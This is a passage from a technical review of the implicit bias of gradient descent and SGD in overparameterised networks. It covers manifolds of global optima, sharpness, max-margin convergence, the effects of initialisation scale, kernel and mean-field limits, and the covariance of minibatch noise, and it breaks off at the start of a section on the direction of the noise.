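# Implicit bias of stochastic gradient descent: which global optima wide overparameterised models reach

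## Many solutions that fit the data equally well

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some of the parameter settings that minimise training loss rather than others. It matters for neural networks because most of them have more parameters than their training data can determine. Many settings therefore fit that data equally well, but their performance on new data ranges from excellent to nearly useless.

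### The vocabulary of training

A model computes an output f(x; θ) from an input x and a list of p adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. In a neural network, most parameters are weights. Each unit in a layer multiplies the outputs of the layer below by its weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer's width is its number of units. The training loss L(θ) measures how badly the model does on its n training examples, for instance as the average squared difference between output and target. A global optimum is a parameter setting with the lowest possible training loss.

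The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. Gradient descent starts from a random setting and repeats the update

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where η is the step size. Full-batch gradient descent uses all the data for every update. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of B examples instead, which is much cheaper and gives a noisy estimate of the full gradient. Gradient flow is the limit of full-batch gradient descent as η goes to zero, a smooth path with no steps and no noise. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, points out that many results on implicit bias concern gradient flow because it is easier to analyse. The differences between the three methods are useful for experiments: SGD departs from gradient flow through both finite steps and batch noise, and full-batch gradient descent departs from it through finite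 steps only.

Weight decay adds to the loss a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. This is an explicit preference chosen by whoever trains the model, so it is an alternative explanation for anything that looks like implicit bias.

Sharpness is how steeply the loss curves upward around a solution. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the p × p matrix of second derivatives of the loss, are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Some researchers measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue and others by the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. These measures can rank solutions differently, because a solution with one steep direction can have a larger top eigenvalue but a smaller trace than a solution with many moderately curved directions.

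### Counting the solutions

An overparameterised model has enough parameters to fit its training data in many ways. These solutions usually form a continuum because there are more parameters than equations to satisfy. Each of the n training examples contributes one equation, f(xᵢ; θ) = yᵢ, and a parameter setting fits the data perfectly when it solves all n equations in the p unknowns. Each equation generally lowers the dimension of the solution set by one. In three-dimensional space, for example, one equation leaves a surface and a second leaves a curve. So n equations should leave a solution set of dimension p − n.

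Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved this heuristic for networks with smooth activation functions and a squared-error loss. After an arbitrarily small change to the data, if one is needed, the set of global optima is either empty or a smooth surface. Its dimension is p − n if each target is a single number and p − ℓn if each target has ℓ components. In the single-number case, the Hessian at a point on the surface has n positive eigenvalues. The other p − n are zero and correspond to the directions in which the parameters can move without worsening the fit, to second order.

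*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) includes a small version of the Inception image classifier with 1,649,402 parameters, trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Ten outputs per image make 500,000 equations, which leaves about 1.15 million dimensions of solutions. This figure is only a guide, because the network uses ReLUs and the theorem assumes smooth activations. Classifiers also usually train on a loss such as cross-entropy, which never quite reaches zero. In the linear case, Vardi explains, the loss approaches zero as the weights grow without limit, so the choice is between directions in which the weights can grow.

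Having more parameters than equations does not guarantee that a solution exists. Cooper's existence proof needs a last hidden layer at least as wide as the number of examples, and *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) places real networks in a more mildly overparameterised regime, where the proof does not apply. Even when a solution exists, training may not reach it. In the experiments of *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024), standard optimisers often ended at minima where the network could fit far fewer examples than it had parameters.

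### The two-weight example

The smallest useful case has two weights, a and b. The model multiplies its input by a and then by b, so f(x) = abx, and its task is to turn the input 1 into the output 1. The loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

Because one equation constrains two parameters, the global optima form a curve, the hyperbola ab = 1. Both weights are positive on one branch and negative on the other. The gradient, with components (ab − 1)b and (ab − 1)a, is zero everywhere on the curve.

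The curvature varies along the curve. At a point where ab = 1, the Hessian has b² and a² on its diagonal and 1 in the other two places. Its determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue, for the direction along the curve, is zero. The other equals the trace, a² + b², so both measures of sharpness are the same here. Because a² + b² ≥ 2ab = 2, the smallest sharpness on the curve is 2, at a = b = 1 and a = b = −1. It is 4.25 at a = 2, b = ½ and about 100 at a = 10, b = 0.1. In *Product-Stability*, Gan (2026) gives the general result that, for any loss that depends only on the product of two weights, the optima include points of arbitrarily high sharpness.

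The expression a² + b² is also the squared norm of the parameters, which weight decay penalises. Biases towards flat solutions and towards small weights therefore lead to the same two points, so the example can illustrate a mechanism but cannot distinguish between the two biases.

### Symmetries of the weights

Multiplying a by any nonzero number and dividing b by the same number leaves their product unchanged. Larger networks have many such symmetries, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. In a ReLU network, one can multiply the weights going into a unit by any positive factor and divide the weights coming out of it by the same factor, because doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output. Between two layers with no nonlinearity, one can multiply one layer's weights by any invertible matrix and the other's by its inverse. The query and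 key weights in a transformer's attention layers can be changed in the same way.

Continuous symmetries like these stretch a single optimum into a connected set. Reordering the units of a layer also preserves the function, but it makes separate copies. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for networks with smooth activations, width determines whether these copies stay separate. Suppose three hidden units are just enough to fit the data, and in only one way apart from reordering. There are then 3! = 6 isolated optima. With a fourth unit, the optima form 60 flat pieces, all joined together. The pieces are joined because the spare unit has no effect while its output weight is zero, so its input weights can change until they match those of a working unit. Output weight can then move from the working unit to the spare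 one until the two have exchanged roles.

Width also affects whether training reaches a global optimum. In the same study, the data came from a network with four hidden units. Networks with five units reached a global optimum from only some of 50 random starts, while networks with 45 units reached one consistently.

The symmetries complicate attempts to explain good performance by flatness. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used ReLU rescaling to make the largest Hessian eigenvalue of a minimum arbitrarily high without changing any predictions. Sharpness is therefore a property of the weights, and it is informative about the function they compute only if training has already favoured certain weights for that function.

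### Choosing a function and choosing weights

Global optima can compute different functions that agree on the training data, or the same function with different weights. Only a difference in function can change the error on new data. A difference in weights alone can still change the sharpness of the minimum, the size of the parameters and what researchers find when they inspect the network.

In the two-weight example, every point on ab = 1 computes the same function, so the solutions differ only in their weights. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues note that linear regression with more coefficients than examples has infinitely many solutions that give different predictions on inputs outside the training data, and that the Hessian is the same at all of them. Curvature therefore cannot explain which of these functions training selects.

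Small nonlinear networks can fit the same data with different functions, and can also compute the same function with different internal activations. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained ReLU networks with two hidden units on XOR, the task of answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Gradient descent from random starts gave six distinct networks in two families, and the two families computed different functions. The researchers then compared wider networks that computed exactly the same function, and found that the patterns of similarity among internal activations could be almost uncorrelated between networks.

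The choice of weights still matters, because training updates the weights and the function changes as a result. Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, compared three kinds of linear network that can all express the same functions, starting them at the same function. Gradient descent took them to different points on the line of global optima, and the end point also depended on the scale of the initial weights. The starting point can also affect the final weights when the learned function is the same. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, found that it determines how SGD divides one learned function among the hidden units.

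### Random labels and bad optima

Two experiments made the choice among functions that fit the data a central problem. In the first, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones, which a network can fit only by memorising them. The small Inception network still reached 100% training accuracy, with the same step sizes and only a modest increase in training time. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about chance. With the true labels, and again without weight decay or data augmentation, the same network reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy. Adding weight decay raised test accuracy only to 86.03%.

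So the architecture can represent pure memorisation, SGD can reach it, and weight decay does not explain the difference between the good result and the bad one. According to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), this moved attention from what a network can represent to the process that selects one solution. A rerun of the test in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that inner layers had low rank with true labels and much higher rank with random ones, which means the weights use few independent directions when there is a pattern to learn. Memorisation is also limited, to about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style language models, according to measurements on random data in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025).

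Random labels change the problem, however, so they leave open whether SGD can reach a bad optimum when the labels are correct. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, showed that it can, using a deliberately bad initialisation. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some of the pixels, gave every copy a random label and trained a network to fit the result. They then trained the network from those weights on the true labels. The table gives test accuracy for ResNet18, another image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was within 0.01 percentage points of 100% in every case.

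| Training on true labels | Random start | Start from random-label weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Plain SGD changed the weights by only about 0.2 of their final size when it began from the bad start, compared with 0.95 from a random start. Test accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by as much as 40%.

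Liu and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation, meaning weight decay and augmentation, deserves more of the credit than SGD's randomness. The momentum row does not fit that conclusion well. Momentum carries part of each update into the next and adds no penalty, yet it repaired almost all the damage. At the setting they used, 0.9, it makes each gradient count roughly ten times, so larger effective steps may be part of the remedy. Liu and colleagues allowed that very large step sizes might also free plain SGD. Nobody trains from such a start in practice, and the experiment shows only that batch noise at ordinary settings is too weak to rescue a network from every starting point, not that the noise has no effect.

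The kind of noise also matters. At an optimum that fits every example exactly, each example's gradient is zero, so SGD has no noise and stops moving. An experiment in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) started at such an optimum, with 48% test accuracy. When random errors were added to the labels during training, the network moved away from that optimum and came within 1% of the accuracy that ordinary SGD reaches from a random start.

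### Candidate causes

Researchers have proposed several reasons why training reaches some optima rather than others, and *Understanding and inverse design of implicit bias in stochastic learning* (2026) covers much of the literature on them. Gradient descent may favour certain solutions even without noise, because the data and the way the weights combine restrict where its steps can lead. The starting point may largely determine the outcome, since training often ends at a nearby optimum. Width changes the shape of the set of optima and how far the weights must travel to reach it. The noise of small batches may keep moving a model along the set after the loss has stopped falling. Large steps may prevent training from settling at sharper optima. Alternatively, solutions that generalise well may fill most of the low-loss region, in which case almost any procedure would find one. Weight decay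 and the architecture can also bias which solution training reaches, so an experiment has to hold both fixed before it can attribute an effect to SGD.

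## What gradient descent selects without noise

Gradient descent without batch noise still reaches some global optima rather than others, depending on the loss, the architecture and the starting point. It is the baseline for SGD, because a bias toward certain optima can be attributed to batch noise only if the same model trained without that noise doesn't show it.

### Regression and the nearest optimum

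A linear model predicts w·x, the sum of the inputs weighted by the coefficients w. With more coefficients than examples, many choices of w fit the data exactly. The squared-error loss ½ Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² has the gradient

Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

Each term of the gradient is a training input multiplied by a number. Every step of gradient descent therefore lies in the span of the data, which is the set of all weighted sums of the training inputs. The displacement from the start w₀ to the end point w∞ also lies in this span.

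Now take any other exact solution w′. It gives the same output as w∞ on every training input, so the difference w′ − w∞ is perpendicular to all of them and hence to their span. The two displacements meet at a right angle, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖w′ − w₀‖² = ‖w∞ − w₀‖² + ‖w′ − w∞‖².

Training ends at w∞, the solution closest to the starting point. If training starts at zero, w∞ is the solution with the smallest norm.

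Suppose a linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ has one training example, with input (1, 2) and target 5. The solutions form the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, and every gradient descent step is parallel to (1, 2). Gradient descent ends at (1, 2) if it starts from the origin, and at (3.4, 0.8) if it starts from (3, 0). The component of the starting weights perpendicular to (1, 2) never changes, because it doesn't affect the model's output on the training example.

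The argument needs only that each update is a weighted sum of training inputs. This holds for small batches as well as the full data set, so the result extends to SGD, as Vardi notes. In this model, batch noise changes the path of training but not the solution it reaches. As the weight decay penalty shrinks to zero, the penalised solution approaches the one with the smallest norm, which gradient descent also reaches from a zero start. The two methods differ only when training starts elsewhere, because weight decay pulls towards zero wherever training begins.

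### Classification and the largest margin

Suppose the labels yᵢ are +1 or −1, the loss is Σᵢ exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ), and the data are linearly separable, meaning that some w gives w·xᵢ the same sign as yᵢ for every example. The logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, behaves the same way for large weights. Since no finite w minimises either loss, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) studies the direction in which w grows, which alone determines the predicted classes.

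Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, identified that direction. They first showed that w must grow without limit. The gradient is never zero at a finite w, because its inner product with any separating vector is a sum of strictly negative terms. With a small enough step size, however, gradient descent must drive the gradient to zero, and that can happen only if the weights diverge. Their main theorem is that after t steps

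w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector with yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every example. This is the maximum-margin classifier, the solution of a hard-margin support vector machine. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets and grows far more slowly than log t for the rest, so the direction of w converges to that of ŵ.

Under the exponential loss, the gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs, and the weight on example i is exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ). If yᵢ w·xᵢ is 10 for one example and 20 for another, the first has about 22,000 times the weight of the second. As w grows, the examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors, therefore supply almost all of each update. The direction of w approaches a non-negative combination of support vectors, which characterises the maximum-margin solution. The length of w grows only logarithmically with training time because its growth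 rate falls exponentially as it gets longer.

This result doesn't depend on the starting point, because the weights grow without limit and any fixed start becomes negligible beside them. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) identifies this as a fundamental difference from regression. The result also doesn't depend on the step size, provided the step is small enough for training to converge, and according to later work the theorem also covers SGD.

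Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is extremely slow. For almost every data set, the gap between the direction of w and the maximum-margin direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t. At that rate, halving the gap that remains after a million steps takes about a trillion steps. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence explains why continued training can help long after the training error reaches zero, even while the validation loss rises. Vardi adds that a model can perform well before it converges, because a much shorter run already achieves a large margin on a large portion of the training set.

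Here too, the minimiser of the loss plus a weight-decay penalty on the squared norm approaches the same maximum-margin direction as the penalty vanishes, though a penalty of fixed strength generally gives a different classifier. The choice of optimiser matters more. Coordinate descent, which updates one weight at a time, maximises the margin with the size of w measured by the sum of its absolute weights, and Soudry and colleagues warn that adaptive methods such as Adam also change the bias. The tail of the loss also matters, and Vardi notes that losses with polynomial tails lead to other directions.

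### Networks with several layers

A largest margin is harder to guarantee in a network because the parameters that determine the margin are multiplied together. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks in which multiplying every parameter by c > 0 multiplies the output by c^L, for a fixed L. A ReLU network without bias terms has this property, with L equal to its number of layers. Bias terms and skip connections generally break it, so the theory excludes residual networks such as ResNet18.

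Because rescaling the parameters changes the raw output, Lyu and Li studied the normalised margin, the smallest value of yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) over the training set divided by ‖θ‖^L. It can rise and fall over short intervals, so they also constructed a smoothed version, which for the exponential loss L(θ) is

log(1/L(θ)) / ‖θ‖^L.

Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, the smoothed margin never decreases. The proof splits the movement of θ into a part that lengthens it and a part that turns it, and shows that any turning raises the smoothed margin. Since the margin has an upper limit, θ cannot keep turning at a steady rate relative to its growth.

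Lyu and Li then showed that any direction θ settles into satisfies the first-order conditions of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every i,

which is equivalent to maximising the normalised margin. A point that satisfies these conditions is called a KKT point, and is the counterpart, for a problem with constraints, of a point where the gradient is zero. For a linear model every KKT point is a maximum. For a deep network it may not be even a local one, so the title of the paper is stronger than its theorem. The start also comes back in, because it can determine which of several KKT points training approaches. The explicit penalty has the firmer guarantee here: for homogeneous networks, the minimisers of the loss with vanishing weight decay do converge to the maximum-margin direction.

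The result for ReLU networks applies to gradient flow, and the version for finite steps needs smoother activations. Training can also take a very long time to approach the limit. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using SGD with a step size of 0.01. After 10,000 epochs, or passes through the data, the normalised margin was only about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ and still rising. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ and the margin reached about 1.2 × 10⁻³. A run of ordinary length at a constant step size therefore stops well short of the theorem's limiting direction. The margin also rose in a network with bias terms, which the theorem does not cover.

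*Flavors of Margin* (2024) generalises the result to steepest descent in any norm, so the margin that training tends to increase depends on the norm the optimiser uses to measure its steps. Neural collapse, in which the last-layer features of each class shrink to one point, is a maximum-margin solution in simplified models of a network's last layers.

### A conserved quantity in the two-weight example

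With a squared loss the optima are finite again, and the start has a lasting effect. In the two-weight example, where the loss is ½(ab − 1)², gradient flow moves the weights according to

da/dt = −(ab − 1)b and db/dt = −(ab − 1)a.

Multiplying the first equation by 2a and the second by 2b shows that a² and b² change at the same rate, −2(ab − 1)ab. Their difference, c = a² − b², therefore keeps its initial value. The weights move along the curve a² − b² = c until they reach the curve of global optima, ab = 1.

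The conserved quantity c = a² − b² determines the sharpness of the end point in advance. Since (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4a²b², the sharpness a² + b² equals √(c² + 4) wherever ab = 1. Training from (0.1, 3), where c = −8.99, ends near (0.33, 3.02) with sharpness about 9.2, compared with the minimum of 2. Dividing the same start by ten gives (0.01, 0.3), where c is about −0.09, and training then ends near (0.98, 1.02) with sharpness about 2.002.

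Both runs learn the same function, but the second reaches an almost perfectly flat, almost minimum-norm solution without batch noise, weight decay or large steps. Researchers who find flat, balanced weights after SGD therefore have to rule out small initialisation as the cause before attributing them to the noise.

The two runs also show where the linear argument stops working. Gradient flow from (0.1, 3) ends at about (0.332, 3.017), while the point on the curve closest to that start is about (0.331, 3.025). The two points are close because the weights barely moved relative to their size. They differ because the gradient changes direction as the weights change, so the displacement no longer stays in a fixed span.

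According to Vardi, a similar law holds in larger networks. In a fully connected network with a homogeneous activation such as the ReLU, gradient flow on any differentiable loss keeps the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring layers constant. If all the layers start small, this difference is small, so the layers stay roughly balanced as they grow. In linear networks, a stronger law holds for whole weight matrices, not only their norms.

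Gradient descent with finite steps does not exactly conserve the imbalance a² − b², even without batch noise. One full-batch step with step size η multiplies the imbalance by exactly 1 − η²(ab − 1)². From (a, b) = (0.1, 3) with η = 0.1, the first step shrinks it by about half a percent. The effect fades as the loss approaches zero, so ordinary step sizes make only a small correction to the gradient-flow prediction.

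### Sparse answers from small starts

The scale of the initial weights can also change the function that a model learns. The simplest demonstration is a diagonal linear network, a linear model whose coefficients are built from products of weights. In the version that Vardi describes, each coefficient is wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at α. Every coefficient therefore starts at zero, so two runs with different α start from the same function.

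Writing gᵢ for the slope of the loss with respect to wᵢ, gradient flow gives duᵢ/dt = −2uᵢgᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = 2vᵢgᵢ. The product uᵢvᵢ therefore never changes from α², and a little algebra gives

dwᵢ/dt = −4√(wᵢ² + 4α⁴) gᵢ.

The square root sets how fast each coefficient responds to the data. If α is large, all coefficients respond at nearly the same speed, and the model behaves like ordinary linear regression started from zero. If α is small, each coefficient's speed is nearly proportional to its current size, so one with a slight lead grows almost exponentially and can fit the data before the others have moved far from zero.

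A single training example with input (1, 2) and target 5 illustrates the change. Solving the equation above for this example gives the following end points.

| Starting scale α | w₁ | w₂ | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 | 2.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.42 | 2.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.49 | 2.51 |

With a large initialisation, training ends at (1, 2), the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. As the initialisation shrinks, the endpoint approaches (0, 2.5), which uses one coefficient and has the smallest sum of absolute values. More generally, Vardi reports that the network minimises the sum of absolute values, or ℓ1 norm, as α goes to zero, and the Euclidean, or ℓ2, norm as α goes to infinity. Which solution generalises better depends on the problem. The ℓ1 solution suits data in which only a few inputs matter.

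Small initial weights lead gradient descent to sparse solutions in diagonal linear networks, but not in every architecture. A fully connected two-layer linear network can compute the same functions, yet it minimises the ℓ2 norm when its initial weights are infinitesimally small. With fresh label noise, diagonal networks can reach sparse solutions even from large initial weights.

In classification, the effect of the initial scale depends on how long training runs. A diagonal network with k layers, trained indefinitely, maximises a margin that favours sparse solutions, whatever the initial scale. If training stops at a fixed loss, even one as low as 10⁻¹⁰, an initial scale that is large for that loss gives the ℓ2 max-margin solution instead. The limit theorems can therefore describe a solution that no actual run would reach.

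### The dispute over matrix factorisation

In matrix factorisation, the task is to recover an unknown d × d matrix from a few measurements, such as some of its entries. The estimate is a product W = W₂W₁ of two d × d matrices, both trained by gradient flow on the squared error. Many matrices fit the measurements, and the architecture doesn't limit the rank of W because the factors are full size. Gradient flow still tends to find a low-rank solution when both factors are initialised near zero.

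According to Vardi, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that training from a small initialisation minimises the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values (the factors by which the matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions). This would be the matrix counterpart of the ℓ1 result. They proved the conjecture for measurement matrices that commute. Later papers gave evidence for and against it, and one formally refuted the general conjecture.

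There may be no norm that explains which solution gradient descent selects. In some matrix completion problems, gradient flow brings the loss towards its global minimum while every norm of the estimate grows without limit, even though finite solutions exist. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has known off-diagonal entries of 1, one known diagonal entry of 0, and a missing diagonal entry z. Its determinant is −1 for every z, so it always has rank two and its singular values always multiply to 1. The nuclear norm, √(z² + 4), is smallest at z = 0, where both singular values equal 1. As z grows, one singular value grows and the other shrinks towards zero, so the matrix gets closer to rank one while every norm diverges.

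The alternative explanation is that gradient flow searches greedily over rank. There is theoretical and empirical evidence that, from an infinitesimal initialisation, it is equivalent to a procedure called Greedy Low-Rank Learning, which gradually increases the rank of the estimate. This fits the behaviour of the diagonal network, where small components grow slowly at first and faster as they get larger. Vardi concludes that the bias is best seen as a heuristic for minimising rank, since nobody has an explicit expression for what it minimises. The heuristic does not automatically carry over to nonlinear networks, because gradient flow on the squared loss has no bias towards low-rank weight matrices in at least some two-layer ReLU networks with small data sets.

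### ReLU units and the squared loss

The linear theory already fails for a single ReLU unit, with prediction max(0, w·x). Examples with w·x ≤ 0 contribute nothing to the gradient, so the set of examples that affect w changes during training. Vardi reports a theorem that no non-trivial function of w describes the solution that gradient flow selects for every data set. However, if training starts from zero and reaches zero loss, the norm of the solution is at most twice the smallest possible.

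The theorem's proof uses a counterexample with three specially chosen data points, which leaves open what happens with more typical data. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, answered this question for random inputs with many more dimensions than there are examples. Such inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, so fitting one example barely changes the model's predictions on the others. They studied full-batch gradient descent with small but finite steps, first on one ReLU unit and then on a pair whose outputs have opposite signs.

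The analysis tracks which examples activate each unit. Training starts from small weights at which every example activates every unit. In the single-unit model, examples with negative targets never activate the unit again after the first step, so it performs linear regression on the examples with positive targets alone. With two units, one ends up fitting the positive targets and the other the negative ones.

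Gradient descent ends close to the minimum-norm solution, at a distance of order √(n/s), where n is the number of examples and s is the total variance of the inputs. When every coordinate has variance 1, s equals the input dimension. With 100 examples and a million such dimensions, the distance is about 0.01, up to constants that depend on the targets. Lai and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same order. The gap arises because the constraints on the minimum-norm solution include the examples that a unit has switched off, whereas gradient descent stops updating on them after the first step.

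These theorems do not cover wide networks. They extend to more than two units only if different groups of units start out active on separate sets of examples. The positive start also matters. In simulations with an ordinary random start, a single unit that began inactive on a positive example stayed inactive on it and ended at a local minimum with a higher loss.

### Two limits of infinite width

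As a network becomes infinitely wide, its behaviour simplifies in one of two ways, depending on how its output and initial weights scale with width.

In the lazy, or kernel, limit the weights stay close to where they started. A very wide network can change its output a great deal even though each weight moves very little, because so many small changes add up. The network is then almost exactly a linear function of its parameters near the start θ₀:

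f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) is a fixed list of features of the input, so training is linear regression on those features and the network learns no new ones. As in linear regression, gradient descent on the squared loss ends at the global optimum nearest to θ₀. The resulting function is the initial network plus the smallest correction needed to fit the data, with size measured in the norm defined by the tangent kernel. This kernel measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of their gradients.

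In the other limit, called the mean-field or feature-learning limit, the output is the average of the m hidden units' contributions, and the distribution of the initial weights does not depend on m. Individual units then have to move a substantial distance to fit the data. As m grows, instead of tracking each unit, one can describe the network by the distribution of the units' weights, which gradient flow changes over time.

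In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chizat and Bach (2020) studied this limit for classification with a logistic or exponential loss. They proved that if gradient flow converges in direction, it converges to the classifier with the largest margin among functions of a given variation norm. A function's variation norm is the least total weight needed to write it as a combination of units. The solution is a true maximum, whereas Lyu and Li's result gives a KKT point, because the margin problem becomes convex at infinite width, where the unknown is a distribution of units.

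The theorem requires the initial units to cover every direction. If they all start at one point, they stay together, and training typically misses the maximum. The theorem also assumes that training converges in direction, and Chizat and Bach left proving this as an open problem. The main proof needs a differentiable activation, such as the squared ReLU. The result for ordinary ReLUs needs a further assumption, which they describe as arguably too strong. The theorem gives no bound on how many units or how much training time a network needs to come near the limit.

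When only the output layer trains and the hidden units keep their random weights, gradient descent still selects a maximum-margin classifier, but for a different norm. This kernel norm sums the squared output weights, whereas the variation norm sums their absolute values, so the two differ in the same way as ℓ2 and ℓ1 in the diagonal network. The kernel norm spreads the weight over many units and gives smooth boundaries between classes, while the variation norm concentrates it on few units and gives boundaries made of straight pieces.

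Chizat and Bach tested the difference in a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden ReLU units. Two input coordinates placed each example in one of nine clusters on a 3 × 3 grid, each cluster had a random class, and the other coordinates were irrelevant. In higher-dimensional versions of the task, training both layers gave a lower test error than training only the output layer. Their theory predicts this advantage because, when a few dimensions suffice to separate the classes, the error bound for the kernel classifier worsens exponentially with the total number of dimensions, while the bound for the variation-norm classifier does not.

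One run can also pass through both regimes. Chizat and Bach started a ReLU network from weights with a standard deviation of 40 and a small initial step size. The classifier first approached the maximum-margin solution for the tangent kernel, then left it and eventually reached the variation-norm solution. In classification the weights must keep growing, so they cannot stay near their initial values, but stopping early enough still gives the kernel solution. Whether a wide network learns features therefore depends on initialisation scale and training time as well as width.

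### Finitely many learned directions

Going by the variation norm, a very wide network might need only a few distinct units. Two-layer ReLU networks often do end up with the input weights and biases of their hidden units aligned along a small number of directions. Most proofs that noise-free training causes this alignment assume a small or balanced initialisation and special data, such as orthogonal inputs.

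Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, removed most of those restrictions for regression, but only by adding noise and an explicit penalty. They studied the mean-field limit of SGD with weight decay and Gaussian noise added to every update. The added noise gives the limiting dynamics a single stationary distribution of weights, which training approaches from almost any starting point. They then examined what happens to that distribution as the noise goes to zero while the weight decay stays positive.

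Any limiting function is continuous and piecewise linear. If the weights also converge in a suitable sense, the hidden units lie along at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a hyperplane can split the training inputs into two groups, counting the split that leaves them all on one side. Ten points on a line give P = 10 and a limit of 19 directions. Ten points in general position in a plane give P = 46 and a limit of 91. No two learned directions have the same training examples on their active side, inactive side and boundary. In an experiment with 1,000 hidden units and two-dimensional inputs, the units collapsed onto a few directions.

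The limit holds for networks of any width, but it is weak in high dimensions. For 100 examples in general position in 99 or more dimensions, it exceeds 10³⁰, far more than the number of units in any real network. Liang and colleagues also point out that having few flat pieces does not by itself guarantee good predictions on new data.

Batch noise plays little part in the result, despite the paper's title. The proofs use the form of the stationary distribution and the shape of the ReLU, but don't depend on how batches are chosen or on the exact kind of noise. They do require weight decay, although its strength affects only how steep the learned function can be, not whether it is piecewise linear. A similar limit holds without any training, since the functions that fit the data exactly with the smallest variation norm need at most 2P units, one more than the limit for noisy SGD. The small number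 of directions therefore seems to come mainly from the penalty, while the injected noise lets training reach such a solution from almost any start.

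## How the noise of SGD moves a model among solutions

The Gaussian noise in Liang and colleagues' theorem pushes the weights equally in every direction, whatever the data. The noise of ordinary SGD comes from the random choice of each batch and depends on the current weights. It shrinks as the fit improves and acts mostly in the directions where the loss is steepest. Although the loss is flat along the set of global optima, this noise can still move the weights from one optimum to another, through an effect that is second order in the step size and adds up over many steps.

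### The size of the noise

Write gᵢ for the gradient of the loss on example i, and g for the full gradient, which is the average of all n of them. A batch gradient averages B of the gᵢ. Its expected value is g, and the noise is the difference between the two. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD*, derived the covariance of this noise, the matrix that records how much it varies in each direction. If SGD draws the batch with replacement, the covariance is C/B, where

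C = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ − ggᵀ.

Drawing without replacement multiplies this by (n − B)/(n − 1), which is zero for the full batch and 0.995 for a batch of 256 out of 50,000 images.

The noise is a weighted sum of the gᵢ whose weights add up to zero, so at any moment it can act in at most n − 1 independent directions. For the small Inception network on CIFAR-10, n − 1 is about 3% of the number of parameters.

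Each update multiplies the noise by η, so one step adds a variance of η²C/B to the weights. One unit of gradient-flow time takes 1/η steps, which together add a variance of ηC/B. Many papers therefore use the ratio of step size to batch size, η/B, to measure the strength of the noise. Doubling both leaves it unchanged. The exact distribution of the noise seems to matter much less. Wu, Hu and colleagues replaced SGD's noise with noise from other distributions that had the same covariance, and it regularised gradient descent about as well.

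This accounting assumes that SGD draws every batch independently. In practice, most people shuffle the data and use each example once per epoch. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, pointed out that the batch gradients of an epoch then add up to the full gradient times the number of batches. So to first order in η, an epoch of shuffled SGD has no noise, and batching can affect where the epoch ends only through terms of order η² and higher.

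### The direction of the noise

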